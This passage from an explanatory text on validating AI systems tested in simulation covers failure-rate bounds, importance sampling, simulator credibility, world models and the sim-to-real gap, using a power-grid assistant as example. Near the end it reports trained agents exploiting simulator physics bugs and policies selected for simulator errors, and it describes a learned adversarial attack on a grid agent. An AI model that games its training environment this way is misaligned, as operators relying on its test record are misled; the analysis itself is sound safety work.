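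Choosing the version that does best in testing can also make the estimated failure rate too low, even if nobody studies the failures. For example, 200 versions of the assistant might each have a true failure probability of 0.0005. Each version would then have only a 0.7% chance of getting through 10,000 cases without a failure. But if the versions fail independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets through. Developers who keep that version and quote the usual limit will claim a failure probability below 0.0003, when the true value is 0.0005.

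If the developers list all 200 versions before testing begins, they can correct for choosing among them by replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/200, which raises the limit to 0.00083. No correction this simple exists when each new version depends on the results of the previous one, because nobody can say in advance how many versions are possible.

The developers can freeze the assistant, draw 10,000 new cases from the operational profile and run them once. If there are no failures, the limit of 0.0003 is valid again. If there are failures and the developers use them to improve the assistant, those cases no longer count as independent evidence about the new version, and the developers need another set. This is easier in a simulator than on a road or in a control room, because new random seeds produce new cases with almost no extra effort. However, new cases cannot correct a mistake in the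 profile or in the simulated physics.

### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, most simulated runs are wasted on cases that the assistant handles easily. Importance sampling makes the difficult cases more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of case *x* under the operational profile, and q(x) the probability with which the testers draw it. After *n* runs, their estimate of the failure probability is

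$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure at } x_i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The indicator **1**[…] equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q weights each failure, so if the testers draw a case a thousand times more often than it occurs in operation, each failure in that case counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average because each case that fails contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x). This requires only that the testers give every case that can fail in operation some chance of selection.

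Suppose that three lines are out in 1 of every 10,000 cases. The testers raise the share of these cases to one half and otherwise leave the mix alone. In 1,000 runs they get 500 three-line cases, of which 25 fail, and 500 ordinary cases, of which none fail. The weight of a three-line case is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so

$$\hat p = \frac{25 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 0.000005$$

or five in a million. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is about a fifth of the estimate. To achieve the same precision by drawing cases from the profile itself, the testers would have to wait for about 25 failures, which would take 5 million runs.

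This saving depends on the testers guessing correctly where the failures are. An ordinary case has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. If one of the 500 ordinary cases had failed, it would have added 0.002 to the estimate, making it about 400 times higher. By the zero-failure bound, 500 clean ordinary cases show only that the failure probability in such cases is below 0.006. The estimate of five in a million is therefore believable only if the testers have other reasons to think that ordinary cases almost never fail. They can use a failure search to help choose which cases to draw more often, though it may miss some.

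The weights also depend on the simulator's probabilities, which may not match those of the real grid. If a storm-prone grid loses three lines ten times as often as the simulated one, and the assistant fails in the same fraction of those cases, the true failure rate is fifty in a million rather than the estimated five. More simulated runs would reduce the standard error but would not correct this error in the estimate.

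### Weighting small regions by how often they occur

For a system that classifies images, it's harder to say what the operational profile is, because almost every image is unique. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a method for estimating the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input:

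1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same true label.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input in operation falls into cell *i*. The team does this by placing a small hump of probability around each recorded input and adding up the humps.
3. Estimate the fraction λᵢ of inputs in the cell that the classifier gets wrong, by trying many small variations. This measures local robustness, meaning how well the classifier's answer withstands small changes to the input.
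4. Combine the two as λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ, which has the same form as the failure probability of the grid assistant under a mix of situations.

When errors are too rare for ordinary sampling, the third step can use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six stages with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of one in a million.

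Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The unweighted average of λᵢ over the cells was 0.30%. Weighting by the profile raised it to 0.49%, because the inputs were concentrated near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes.

That figure is questionable because the classifier's error on the test set was 1.8%, nearly four times as high. The team assumes that its data follow the operational profile, so the test error directly estimates the same probability. One possible cause of the gap is how the method treats cells that contain no data. It takes the classifier's majority answer there as the true label, so it counts no errors in a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong. The published upper limit, 0.4899%, is also questionable because it follows from the published variance only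 if the variance is treated as a standard deviation. Taking the square root, as the team's formula requires, would give a limit of about 0.88%.

The main case study is an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment on the seabed and then docks by itself. The team simulated a BlueROV2, a small underwater robot, in a tank with the same dimensions as the one in their laboratory. A neural network had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. The team collected its training images in a larger simulated pool so that the network would not simply learn the tank. Each image consisted of 196,608 numbers, which made the space of possible images far too large to divide into cells, so a second network compressed each image to eight numbers. The team estimated the profile in this compressed space and tested a random sample of cells. The profile was fairly flat, and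 the weighted and unweighted results were close. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from deliberately altered images, lowered the estimated probability of error.

The team had planned a test in the real tank but not yet run it. Their later physical tests used another machine, a Jackal ground vehicle that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. In those tests, adversarial training lowered the network's mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the system less reliable. The result is a reason for caution when carrying a training recipe from one task to another, but it can't confirm or refute the estimate for the underwater robot, because the vehicle, the task and the images were all different.

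### Testing a grid agent with faulty measurements

A profile for the grid assistant would have to include not only outages and weather but also the wrong or missing measurements that sometimes occur in real operation. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested how bad measurements affect a trained agent in Grid2Op. They used a standard model grid with 14 nodes and an existing agent that changes the connections in substations. A second program altered the measurements the agent received but left the simulated grid unchanged. They averaged the results over 35 runs, each lasting up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks of simulated time.

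The team compared three ways of altering the data:

- **Random faults.** At each step, with a chance between 20% and 100%, one more measurement goes wrong. It drops to zero in a fifth of cases and otherwise changes by a random factor. Faults last half an hour on average.
- **Calculated distortions.** At every step, the program shifts the measurements by up to 10% in whatever direction makes the agent's best action look least attractive. The team chose 10% because earlier research had found that grid software does not detect smaller errors.
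- **A learned attack.** Reinforcement learning trains an adversary to choose when to interfere and how. It can replace up to three values with zero or a very large number, or distort the data by up to 10% to provoke a particular action.

With random faults at the 20% setting, the agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did with clean data. Total reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of normal under the random faults and the calculated distortions, except when a new random fault arrived at every step. Both fell below 30% of normal under the learned attack.

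| | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Similarity of the new action to the original (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance per step | 6.1 | 0.005 |
| Random faults, 100% chance per step | 33.7 | 0.004 |
| Calculated distortions | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| Learned attack | 53.4 | 0.025 |

The calculated distortions rarely changed the agent's decision, and when they did, the new action was often related to the old one. The random faults changed the decision more often, and the new actions were almost unrelated to the old ones. Even when the grid survived, the agent needed more actions to earn the same reward. Tjhay and colleagues also measured how quickly performance recovered, but this result is hard to use because their text contradicts their table. They write that recovery took longer under the calculated distortions than under random faults, but the table shows an average of 467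 steps under the calculated distortions and 527 under random faults at the 20% setting.

None of these results is a failure rate for real operation. The learned attack shows how badly the agent can do against a determined opponent, but not how often such an opponent will appear. The random faults come closer to an operational profile, but only if real sensors fail about as often as the simulated ones. Even the mildest setting introduces a new fault every 25 minutes on average. The sample is also small. If all 35 runs had ended without a grid failure, the zero-failure bound would still have allowed failures in up to 8% of such four-week runs.

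The study does show that an agent's record with clean data can be a poor guide to its performance with faulty data. Suppose that all of the invented assistant's 10,000 simulated cases used perfect measurements, and that a measurement is missing in 2% of real cases. The simulated cases put no limit on the failure rate in that 2%, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises from 0.0003 to just over 0.02. To lower it, the developers would have to simulate missing measurements as often as they occur on the real grid, and they would need the operator's records to find out how often that is.

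## When a simulator is credible for a given use

A failure rate from simulated runs applies to a real grid only if the simulator is credible, meaning that trust in its results is justified for one stated use. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which the agency first developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, also limits validation to a stated use in its definition of the term.

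Grid2Op can therefore be judged valid only for a stated question, accuracy and range of conditions. For example, the developers of the grid assistant could ask whether the simulator predicts the load on the most heavily loaded line, five minutes after a recommendation, to within 2% of the line's thermal limit, when at most two lines are out of service. Changing the question, the accuracy or the conditions changes the evidence they need. A simulator that is accurate to 2% can't show which of two actions is better if their results differ by half a per cent. It may also predict loads well and voltages badly, so NASA allows each output of a model its own range of validity.

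Under the standard, developers record a model's intended use at the outset and its permissible uses once they have tested it. Anyone who later wants to use the model has to compare their purpose with the permissible uses. Grid2Op is a research testbed, so a team that relies on it to approve an assistant for a control room is proposing a new use and has to supply its own evidence for that use.

### Fidelity and visual realism

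Fidelity is how accurately a simulator reproduces selected properties of the real thing. A simulator can have low fidelity in most respects and still be credible if the properties it gets wrong don't affect the answer.

A handbook that NASA (2026) published to accompany the standard gives an example from the International Space Station. Engineers needed to predict how much current the solar arrays would deliver when other parts of the station shaded them. Their software used a simplified shape for the station and took little account of the Sun's apparent width or of light reflected from nearby hardware. Its predictions closely matched video stills and measurements of the arrays' current from orbit, and NASA gives the model the top score for validation. The simplified shape and lighting would probably still make the model unsuitable for training a docking camera.

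A simulator can produce realistic pictures and still be unreliable for a given use. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of neural networks that generate video of what a legged robot would see as it moved. The footage looked convincing, but the best network scored only 0.341 out of 1 for path planning. Someone judging the networks by eye would have wrongly trusted them to show where the robot could go.

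### Checking the calculations

To assess a simulator, engineers first verify it by checking its code and the size of the numerical errors in its results. They then compare it with a real grid.

Developers could first test the grid simulator on a case they can solve by hand. Suppose 300 MW flows from one substation to another along two parallel lines. If losses are ignored, the power divides in inverse proportion to the lines' reactance, a measure of how strongly each opposes alternating current. If line 2 has twice the reactance of line 1, line 1 carries 200 MW and line 2 carries 100 MW. A simulator that gives any other answer under the same assumptions has a mistake in its code or data.

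Larger grids cannot be solved by hand, and the solver approaches the answer in steps until the remaining error falls below a set tolerance. The engineers can tighten the tolerance until the computed flows stop changing.

NASA warns against comparing a model with measurements before this work is complete. If the two disagree, engineers may blame the model's design for a coding error. The two may also agree only because errors cancel. A coding error that makes a flow 5% too high can hide a wrong reactance that makes it 5% too low, and the match will disappear when conditions change.

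### Calibration and validation

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters to bring its results closer to measurements. Suppose the simulator predicted 200 MW and 100 MW on the two lines, but meters on the real lines read 180 MW and 120 MW. The engineers can make the simulator reproduce both readings exactly by lowering the simulated reactance of line 2 from 2 times that of line 1 to 1.5 times.

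The engineers chose the ratio to produce that agreement, so it is not evidence that the simulator is right. The original reactance may have been correct and one of the meters faulty. To validate the simulator, they need measurements they did not use for calibration. For example, at a total flow of 450 MW, the adjusted model predicts 270 MW on line 1 and 180 MW on line 2, which a new pair of readings could contradict.

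If the developers split five-minute readings at random between the calibration and validation sets, almost every validation reading will have a near-identical neighbour in the calibration set, and the test will be too easy. Holding back whole weeks for validation would be better. Holding back whole switching arrangements would be better still, because this assistant works by changing the connections inside substations. A simulator might match a year of readings from the usual arrangement and still fail as soon as someone opens a connection.

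NASA notes that a complex simulation may need hundreds of adjustments, and that an adjustment that improves one scenario can make others worse. If no reasonable adjustment gives the required match, the form of the model is suspect and the engineers have to return to its design.

The measurements need checking too. Control rooms commonly run a state estimator, which combines meter readings with a model of the grid to produce a consistent estimate of all the flows. If the developers validate their simulator against the estimator's output, they are partly comparing one model with another, and both may contain the same wrong reactance. Raw meter readings are noisier but provide a better test.

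### Uncertainty in the parameters and in the form of the model

After calibration, the engineers still don't know the reactance ratio exactly. If *r* is the reactance of line 2 divided by that of line 1, and *P* is the total flow, the flow on line 1 is

$$F_1 = P\,\frac{r}{1+r}$$

Suppose the measurements are compatible with any ratio between 1.4 and 1.6. At 450 MW, line 1 could then carry from 263 to 277 MW. This is uncertainty in a parameter, and more or better readings would reduce it.

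The formula is also a simplification because it ignores losses and differences in voltage. Suppose that even with the best ratio, and after allowing for meter errors, the predictions differ from the held-back readings by up to 8 MW. This suggests uncertainty in the form of the model, which a more precise ratio would not remove. Adding both uncertainties in the worst direction gives a range of about 255 to 285 MW.

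If line 1 has a limit of 280 MW, the simulator's central prediction of 270 MW passes, but the real line might be overloaded because the prediction has an uncertainty of about 15 MW. The developers can be confident of a pass only when the simulated flow is below about 265 MW, or 95% of the limit.

This affects how the developers should read the assistant's record of 10,000 cases without a failure. Suppose the worst line ended between 95% and 100% of its limit in 600 of those cases. If the same relative uncertainty applies to every line, they have 9,400 clear passes and 600 cases that the simulator is too imprecise to decide. The zero-failure bound of 0.0003 counts all 600 as successes. Such cases may well be common, because a reward that penalises unnecessary curtailment encourages the assistant to stop just inside the limit.

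NASA requires anyone who reports simulation results to decision makers to include an estimate of the uncertainty, in numbers or words, or to state clearly that none is available. Under its standard, a model matches measurements only if their ranges of uncertainty at least partly overlap. This test is weak by itself because an imprecise meter has a wide range, which makes overlap more likely. According to NASA's handbook, overlapping ranges could still fail a stricter criterion, such as 99% confidence that the error is below 1%. The handbook also advises engineers to set the criterion before they see the comparison, so that time or budget pressure can't influence what counts as good enough.

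### Where the simulator has not been tested

A model's domain of validation is the region of inputs within which its results agree with the comparison data. NASA lets engineers use a model outside this domain, but they must attach a warning to the results that gives the type of limit they exceeded, how far they exceeded it, and the likely effect.

A region of this kind makes sense for quantities that vary smoothly, such as demand, but switching arrangements have no comparable intermediate values. Validating the simulator for 50 arrangements would give the developers no direct evidence about a 51st.

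This is a particular problem when an AI system trains in the simulator, because the system's choices determine which parts of the simulator it uses. Human operators tend to reuse familiar arrangements, so most measurements come from those. Reinforcement learning tries many others, and may settle on some only because of a simulator error. The developers can list the arrangements that the trained assistant recommends and check how many appear in the measurements. If 3,000 of the 10,000 simulated cases ended in an arrangement that the real grid has never used, NASA's warning would apply to those 3,000 cases.

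The domain can also shrink over time. A new line or a replaced transformer changes the real flows. NASA requires guidance on when a model becomes obsolete. Liu and David recommend digital twins for this problem. A digital twin is a simulator that stays connected to the physical system it represents, so it can collect new measurements, or even run small experiments, when its information is missing or out of date. A grid operator would presumably allow the measurements more readily than the experiments.

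### What the meters cannot validate

Engineers can validate the simulator's power flows against meter readings of current, power and voltage, together with records of which switches were open at the time. They could use temperature sensors on the lines to validate a model of how quickly the lines heat up, but none of these measurements can validate a model of the people in the control room.

The developers' simulator applies each recommendation at once, but an operator in a real control room might accept it after ten minutes, change it or ignore it. Meter readings show the flow before and after a switch opened, but not whether the operator followed the advice, misread it or had already decided to do the same thing. Logs of past actions are only a little better, because they record how operators behaved without the assistant, and its advice may change their behaviour.

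To validate a model of operators, the developers would need to watch operators using the assistant, for example in a training room connected to the simulator, and record how long they took and which recommendations they refused. Even then, operators who know that the grid is simulated may take more risks. Without these data, the simulator may be credible for testing whether an action would clear the overload, but not whether the assistant and its operator would clear it in time.

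### How much evidence a decision needs

Nobody can validate every output under every condition, so engineers have to decide how much validation effort each use needs. NASA suggests judging this by the simulation's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision, each rated on five levels. Influence is "controlling" if the simulation is the only information available, and "negligible" if ample data from the real system exist. Consequence runs from negligible to catastrophic. A grid of the 25 combinations shows where NASA's whole standard should apply, where managers may decide, and where there is little need for it.

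A simulation-only system has no record in real operation, so under NASA's scheme the simulation's influence is at least "moderate", the middle level. It is that low only if there are ample real data from a similar system and credible results from another model. If Grid2Op is the only evidence for the assistant, its influence is "controlling", and the whole standard should apply whenever a wrong decision could have even moderate consequences. With moderate influence, the whole standard should apply only if the consequences could be catastrophic. Real data from a similar system can therefore reduce how much the developers have to prove about the simulator.

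The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) combines the same two factors, influence and consequence, into what it calls model risk in V&V 40, its standard for computer models of medical devices. According to NASA, V&V 40 adapts several concepts from NASA's own standard. For each part of the assessment, engineers list possible activities from least to most rigorous and choose a level that matches the risk. For the grid simulator, validation might range from a comparison with one published example, through a week of meter readings, to a year of readings that includes storms and unusual switching. The published example might be enough for a classroom exercise. Engineers would need the full year before letting the assistant advise operators during real overloads based on simulated evidence alone.

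NASA's scale for validation, from 0 to 4, also shows what better evidence would look like:

- **Level 1:** the concept of the model is sound on paper.
- **Level 2:** at least some important results match measurements from a similar system.
- **Level 3:** all important results match measurements of the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range.
- **Level 4:** all results match measurements of the real system in its actual environment, over its whole range.

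Level 0 means there is too little evidence to judge. A more detailed simulator can replace the measurements only if it has itself reached the level in question. Developers who check Grid2Op's fast solver against a slower, more accurate one therefore can't claim a higher level for the fast solver than the slower one has reached. NASA requires engineers to report the level they reached and any shortfall from the target they set, but it doesn't prescribe a minimum level for any use, so a project can comply with the standard and still have a poorly validated simulator.

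### World models

All of this assumes that people wrote the simulator's rules. A world model is a neural network that learns the rules from recorded data. It takes the current observation and an action and generates the next observation, such as the next frame of a driving video. Developers have begun to use world models to test AI systems as well as to train them. In a test, the AI system acts and the world model generates what happens next. The resulting sequence, called a rollout, is judged a success or a failure.

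A hypothetical grid example shows why such verdicts need their own tests. Suppose the developers replace Grid2Op with a world model trained on ten years of control-room records. In those records, operators opened a certain connection 400 times, always when demand was low, and no line was overloaded afterwards. The model may learn that opening the connection is always followed by normal loads. If the assistant recommends opening it at peak demand, the model may again predict normal loads, although the real lines would overload. A power-flow solver could calculate the overload from the laws of circuits, without a recorded example.

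The network learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the current observation o and action a, only for combinations of o and a that appear in its data. The people who produced the data did not choose their actions at random, so some combinations are rare or missing. A system under test may produce those combinations. Oefinger and colleagues call this problem the action-coverage gap.

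A score for visual realism can't show whether a simulator responds to actions as the real world does. The usual score, Fréchet Video Distance, compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos without accounting for the actions that led to them. A world model could therefore score well even if it generated realistic video of a car driving straight ahead whatever the steering command.

Engineers can test both a conventional simulator and a world model by repeating a real run's actions in it and comparing the outcomes. Oefinger and colleagues argue that a world model's sim-to-real gap, unlike a conventional simulator's, is impossible to measure because the model generates futures that nobody has recorded, but conventional simulators such as Grid2Op do this too. For cases between the tested ones, a conventional simulator still applies the same physical laws, whereas a world model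 has only its training data to support its predictions.

NASA extends its general approach to AI models that predict how a real system will respond. It asks for a test on independent data and for evidence that the training data include abnormal conditions and aren't "too clean".

### Admissibility levels for world models

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should pass, in order, before its verdicts count as evidence:

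| Level | What developers must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The generated world looks realistic and stable | Comparison with real video |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results | Rollouts that vary systematically with the commanded action |
| L2 | Responses are correct within declared limits | Stated training conditions, a maximum rollout length, and a detector that refuses inputs outside the limits |
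| L3 | Failures at or beyond the limits can be traced to the world model or to the tested system | Known signs of failure and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4 | Within the limits, good results in the world model predict good results in reality | A measured correlation with real outcomes |

Passing L0 and L1 isn't enough to make any verdict valid. At L1, a world model might turn the car left when commanded to, but too fast for any real tyre to grip the road.

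The team applied the lower levels to two driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), using 400 short clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping. They gave each model a path to follow, and a separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
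| The same, with more weight on motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Distance from real driving paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Rollouts with the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Mean distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Rollouts that ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest tested duration with a mean error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced more realistic video than Epona but followed commands much less well, carrying out the commanded manoeuvre only a third of the time. A developer who chose a test simulator for its video realism would therefore have picked the one that was worse at following commands. Random guessing among eight manoeuvres would be right 12.5% of the time, so both models do respond to commands and pass L1.

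The reversal is less clear-cut on the visual side. Vista leads by only about 5% on the standard video score, and Epona's driving paths were slightly more realistic. The comparison also covers just one pair of models, which differ in design, size and training data. For Vista, the team scored rollouts that others had published, but they generated Epona's themselves through an adapter. Oefinger and colleagues claim only that a model with better visual quality can follow commands less well, and one clear case is enough to show that.

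Both models' results are poor if the purpose is to test a safety system. SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system, acts when a collision is less than four seconds away, and even Epona's average error passes 1.8 metres within four seconds. The team chose 1.8 metres as the threshold because it is half the width of an American traffic lane. It is also about the width of a car, so an error of that size can turn a collision into a near miss. Both models were also bad at starting and stopping, which makes them less suitable for testing an emergency brake.

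Neither model met more than part of L2. The team measured how long the models kept to the commanded path, but did not check their responses against real physics or build a detector for unfamiliar inputs. They acknowledge that there is no general method yet for building such a detector, that failure data for L3 are scarce, and that nobody has shown whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

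Some evidence also supports using world models for evaluation. WorldGym (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a world model to evaluate programs that control robots handling objects. Oefinger and colleagues report that the programs' ranking in the world model correlated with their real results. This is the kind of evidence L4 calls for, and it shows that the gap between a world model and reality can be measured at least in part.

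Vista and Epona show that good pictures don't guarantee correct responses, but WorldGym shows that a world model's responses can still be good enough to rank some programs. Developers could use such a ranking to choose between versions of a system, provided that the training data cover the ways those versions act. They could not use it to estimate how often each version fails. If two robot programs fail in 10% and 20% of attempts, and the world model predicts 1% and 2%, the ranking is correct but both failure rates are ten times too low.

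## Where simulation and reality differ

Some of Grid2Op's results will differ from what happens on a real grid, however carefully its developers validate it. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real case, which starts from the same situation and contains the same actions, as nearly as possible. For example, if the simulator puts a line at 97% of its limit after a recommendation, and the real line reaches 102% after the same recommendation with the same demand and outages, the gap is five percentage points.

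*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap from several problems often confused with it. One is domain shift, a difference between two distributions of data, usually those of training and use. Moving the assistant to the stormy region is a domain shift, and its failure rate would rise there even if every case went exactly as simulated. Another is lack of robustness. If the assistant changes its recommendation whenever a reading moves by 1%, its developers can discover this using only the simulator.

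Some simulators give different results when engineers repeat the same run. This random variation can hide a reality gap or be mistaken for one. For example, if repeated runs put the load on a power line anywhere between 95% and 99% of its limit, a reading of 98% on the real line is not evidence of a gap.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, also define a performance gap, the difference between a policy's average score in simulation and in reality:

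$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

A simulator can disagree with reality in many cases even when the performance gap is small. If the assistant fails in 5 of 100 simulated cases, and in 5 different ones when operators repeat all 100 on a real grid, its success rate is 95% both times, but the simulator was wrong about ten cases. Conversely, a simulator could put every load three points too low without changing any pass or fail result, provided the assistant always keeps the lines below 90%. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore consider a perfect simulator unnecessary as well as impractical.

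### False clearance and false alarm

A false clearance is a case that passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm is the reverse.

A false clearance harms the people who use the system. A real line can overload after operators follow a recommendation they had reason to trust because of the test report. A false alarm mostly wastes engineers' time, because they look for a defect in the assistant when the fault is in the simulator. They may also reject a sound system, or damage it by fixing something that wasn't broken.

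The harm from false alarms during training is harder to see. If the simulator wrongly shows that a switching action causes an overload, the assistant learns to avoid that action and may cut wind output instead. Later tests will not reveal the mistake, because the assistant never recommends the action. A false alarm appears as a failure in simulation, so any errors in the assistant's final record of 10,000 cases without a failure must be false clearances.

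A stricter pass criterion reduces false clearances but increases false alarms. In 600 of the 10,000 cases, the worst line ended between 95% and 100% of its limit. Suppose the real line would overload in 30 of those. Accepting only results below 95% would then avoid 30 false clearances but create 570 false alarms, which is worthwhile if one false clearance does more harm than 19 false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend stricter criteria where false clearances have more serious consequences, and ask researchers to report the resulting increase in false alarms.

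### Where the differences come from

Aljalbout and colleagues describe the reality gap as many smaller gaps with separate causes, and warn against treating it as one. Their survey is about robots, but most of the causes have a counterpart on a power grid.

Errors in the simulated physics are the most familiar cause of the gap. Robot simulators rarely model the battery, for example. A real battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which reduces the force the motors can produce, so a fast movement that works in simulation can fall short on the robot. In power-grid simulators, a fast solver may ignore reactive power, the part of the flow that swings back and forth without delivering energy but still heats the line. If a line with a limit of 100 MVA carries 95 MW of active power and 40 MVAr of reactive power, the fast solver calculates a load of 95% of the limit, but the actual load is √(95²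 + 40²) ≈ 103 MVA, an overload.

Sensing differs because a simulator has an exact record of its own state. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which is about robot hands, points out that simulators often supply an object's exact position, while a real robot has to estimate it from cameras. Adding random noise in simulation helps only if it resembles the real errors. Many simulators generate a new error for each reading, but real errors often persist from one reading to the next. Suppose the simulated meters have independent errors of about 3%. Averaging nine readings reduces the typical error to about 1%, so training will favour an assistant that relies on averages. But if a real meter reads 3% low because of a wrong setting, all nine readings will be 3% low and averaging them won't reduce the error.

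Timing is easy to overlook. In the loop described earlier, the simulator computes the next state only after the agent has returned an action. An assistant that takes four minutes to compute an answer therefore gets the same simulated record as one that takes a second. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that the longest delays often matter more than the average. A car travelling at 40 m/s covers two metres in 50 milliseconds, and a single late steering command can be enough to lose control. (They illustrate the sudden loss of stability with a conceptual sketch, not with measurements.)

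The grid is slower, but it has deadlines too. Suppose automatic protection disconnects a line after 15 minutes of overload. Measurements take two minutes to arrive, the assistant computes for one minute and the operator needs ten, for a total of 13. In one case in a hundred, the computer is busy and the assistant takes four minutes. The operator then acts after 16 minutes, one minute after the line has been disconnected. The average delay rises by less than two seconds, so an engineer who monitors only the average will not notice the problem.

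Simulators tend to represent people as simple agents with fixed habits. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that pulls out, driving software can learn to pull out in front of anyone. In Grid2Op, prepared time series supply the demand, so nobody outside the assistant's grid reacts to what it does. On a real grid, an action that relieves one line may push power into a neighbouring operator's network, and that operator may then switch a line and push the power back. Recorded data have the same weakness. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a fixed driving recording cannot show how a car's actions would have changed what it observed next.

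Some events never happen in simulation because nobody built them in. Suppose a grid simulator disconnects lines only one at a time. In a real substation, a fault on a busbar, the conductor that joins several lines, can disconnect five at once, and the simulator will never produce that case, however many times it is run.

Learned simulators can miss events in the same way. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained neural networks to imitate a four-legged robot from a 200-second recording that contains no falls. Every simulator trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in a separate physics model, though the missing falls may be only part of the reason.

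A model that was accurate when built can also become inaccurate later. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot that gradually wore holes in its feet while learning. The grid assistant could similarly change the equipment it depends on, because if it recommends far more switching than operators used to do, the switches will wear faster than expected from past records. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that updating a simulator can improve its match with reality in some conditions while changing it in others, so earlier comparisons may no longer apply.

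These causes can combine. Maghsoumi and Fallah argue that a racing car can become unstable even when its physical, sensing and timing errors each look acceptable alone. Errors can also add up to exceed a margin on the grid. Suppose the solver calculates a load 2% too low, a meter reads 2% low, and demand grows by 2% before the operator acts. A 5% margin covers any two of these errors, but all three together come to about 6%.

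The simulator may predict every flow correctly and still score the outcome incorrectly. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this an objective gap and gives the example of a robot that inserts a part to the right depth. The simulator scores this as a success, but the part would not hold in a real fixture. Similarly, the assistant might clear an overload but cut off the route a repair crew needs for the next job.

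### Why training widens the gap

Training reinforces actions that look effective only because of errors in the simulator. It also searches for such actions, so it finds errors that would rarely come up by chance.

In this example, four policies differ only in how they respond to one common overload. The reward increases as the load on the most heavily loaded line decreases.

| Policy's action | Load in simulation | Load in reality | Simulator's error |
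|---|---|---|---|
| A: shift production | 98% | 94% | +4 points |
| B: cut wind output | 99% | 96% | +3 points |
| C: split substation 1 | 103% | 99% | +4 points |
| D: split substation 2 | 92% | 103% | −11 points |

Training selects D, which has the lowest load in simulation and is the only one of the four that fails in reality. The simulator isn't biased overall, since its four errors add up to zero. D wins because of its error. A wrong reactance on a connection that operators hardly ever use could cause an error like that. (C is a false alarm, and training would discard it.)

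Testing on new random cases can correct for picking the luckiest of 200 versions, but it cannot expose the error in D, because that error repeats in every simulated case that involves the same connection. Training can also make an assistant rely on a rare simulator error. If the simulator models 1% of switching arrangements incorrectly, an assistant choosing at random would use one of them in about 1 in 100 cases, but a trained assistant may use one in almost every case.

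Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show mathematically that errors need not favour any particular policy for this to happen. They consider training on *n* simulators with randomly drawn parameters. Let $\hat J_n(\pi)$ be a policy's average score on those *n* simulators, and J(π) its average over all the simulators that could have been drawn. Then

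$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\right] \;\ge\; \max_\pi J(\pi)$$

In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the best policy overall. That policy's sample score equals its true score on average, so the average of the highest scores is at least the best true score. Muratore and colleagues call the difference between that average and the best true score the simulation optimisation bias. It is zero only if the best policy overall also scores highest in every sample.

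An optimiser that picks the action with the lowest simulated load tends to underestimate the real load, and this bias grows with the number of actions. Suppose every action would leave the worst line at a real load of 99%, and the simulator's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest simulated load would average about 96% among 10 actions and about 92.5% among 1,000. Errors in a real simulator are not independent, but a grid with more than 65,000 discrete actions still gives an optimiser many chances to pick one whose load is underestimated.

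*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The agents kept finding bugs in the physics engine, even after the researchers fixed an earlier one, and the seekers eventually learned to surf on boxes to get past the hiders' forts. *The Open Ant* reports that policies also exploited simulator inaccuracies in its team's early experiments.

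Such stories show that exploitation happens but not how often, and they may make it seem easier to spot than it is. Anyone watching the game can see a seeker surfing on a box, but action D would look like ordinary switching. Exploitation is not inevitable, since Aljalbout and colleagues list walking robots and racing drones that learned in simulation and then worked in reality. Maghsoumi and Fallah call it a "performance flip" when the policy that ranks highest in simulation does worse than its rivals on hardware.

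### What the training remedies assume

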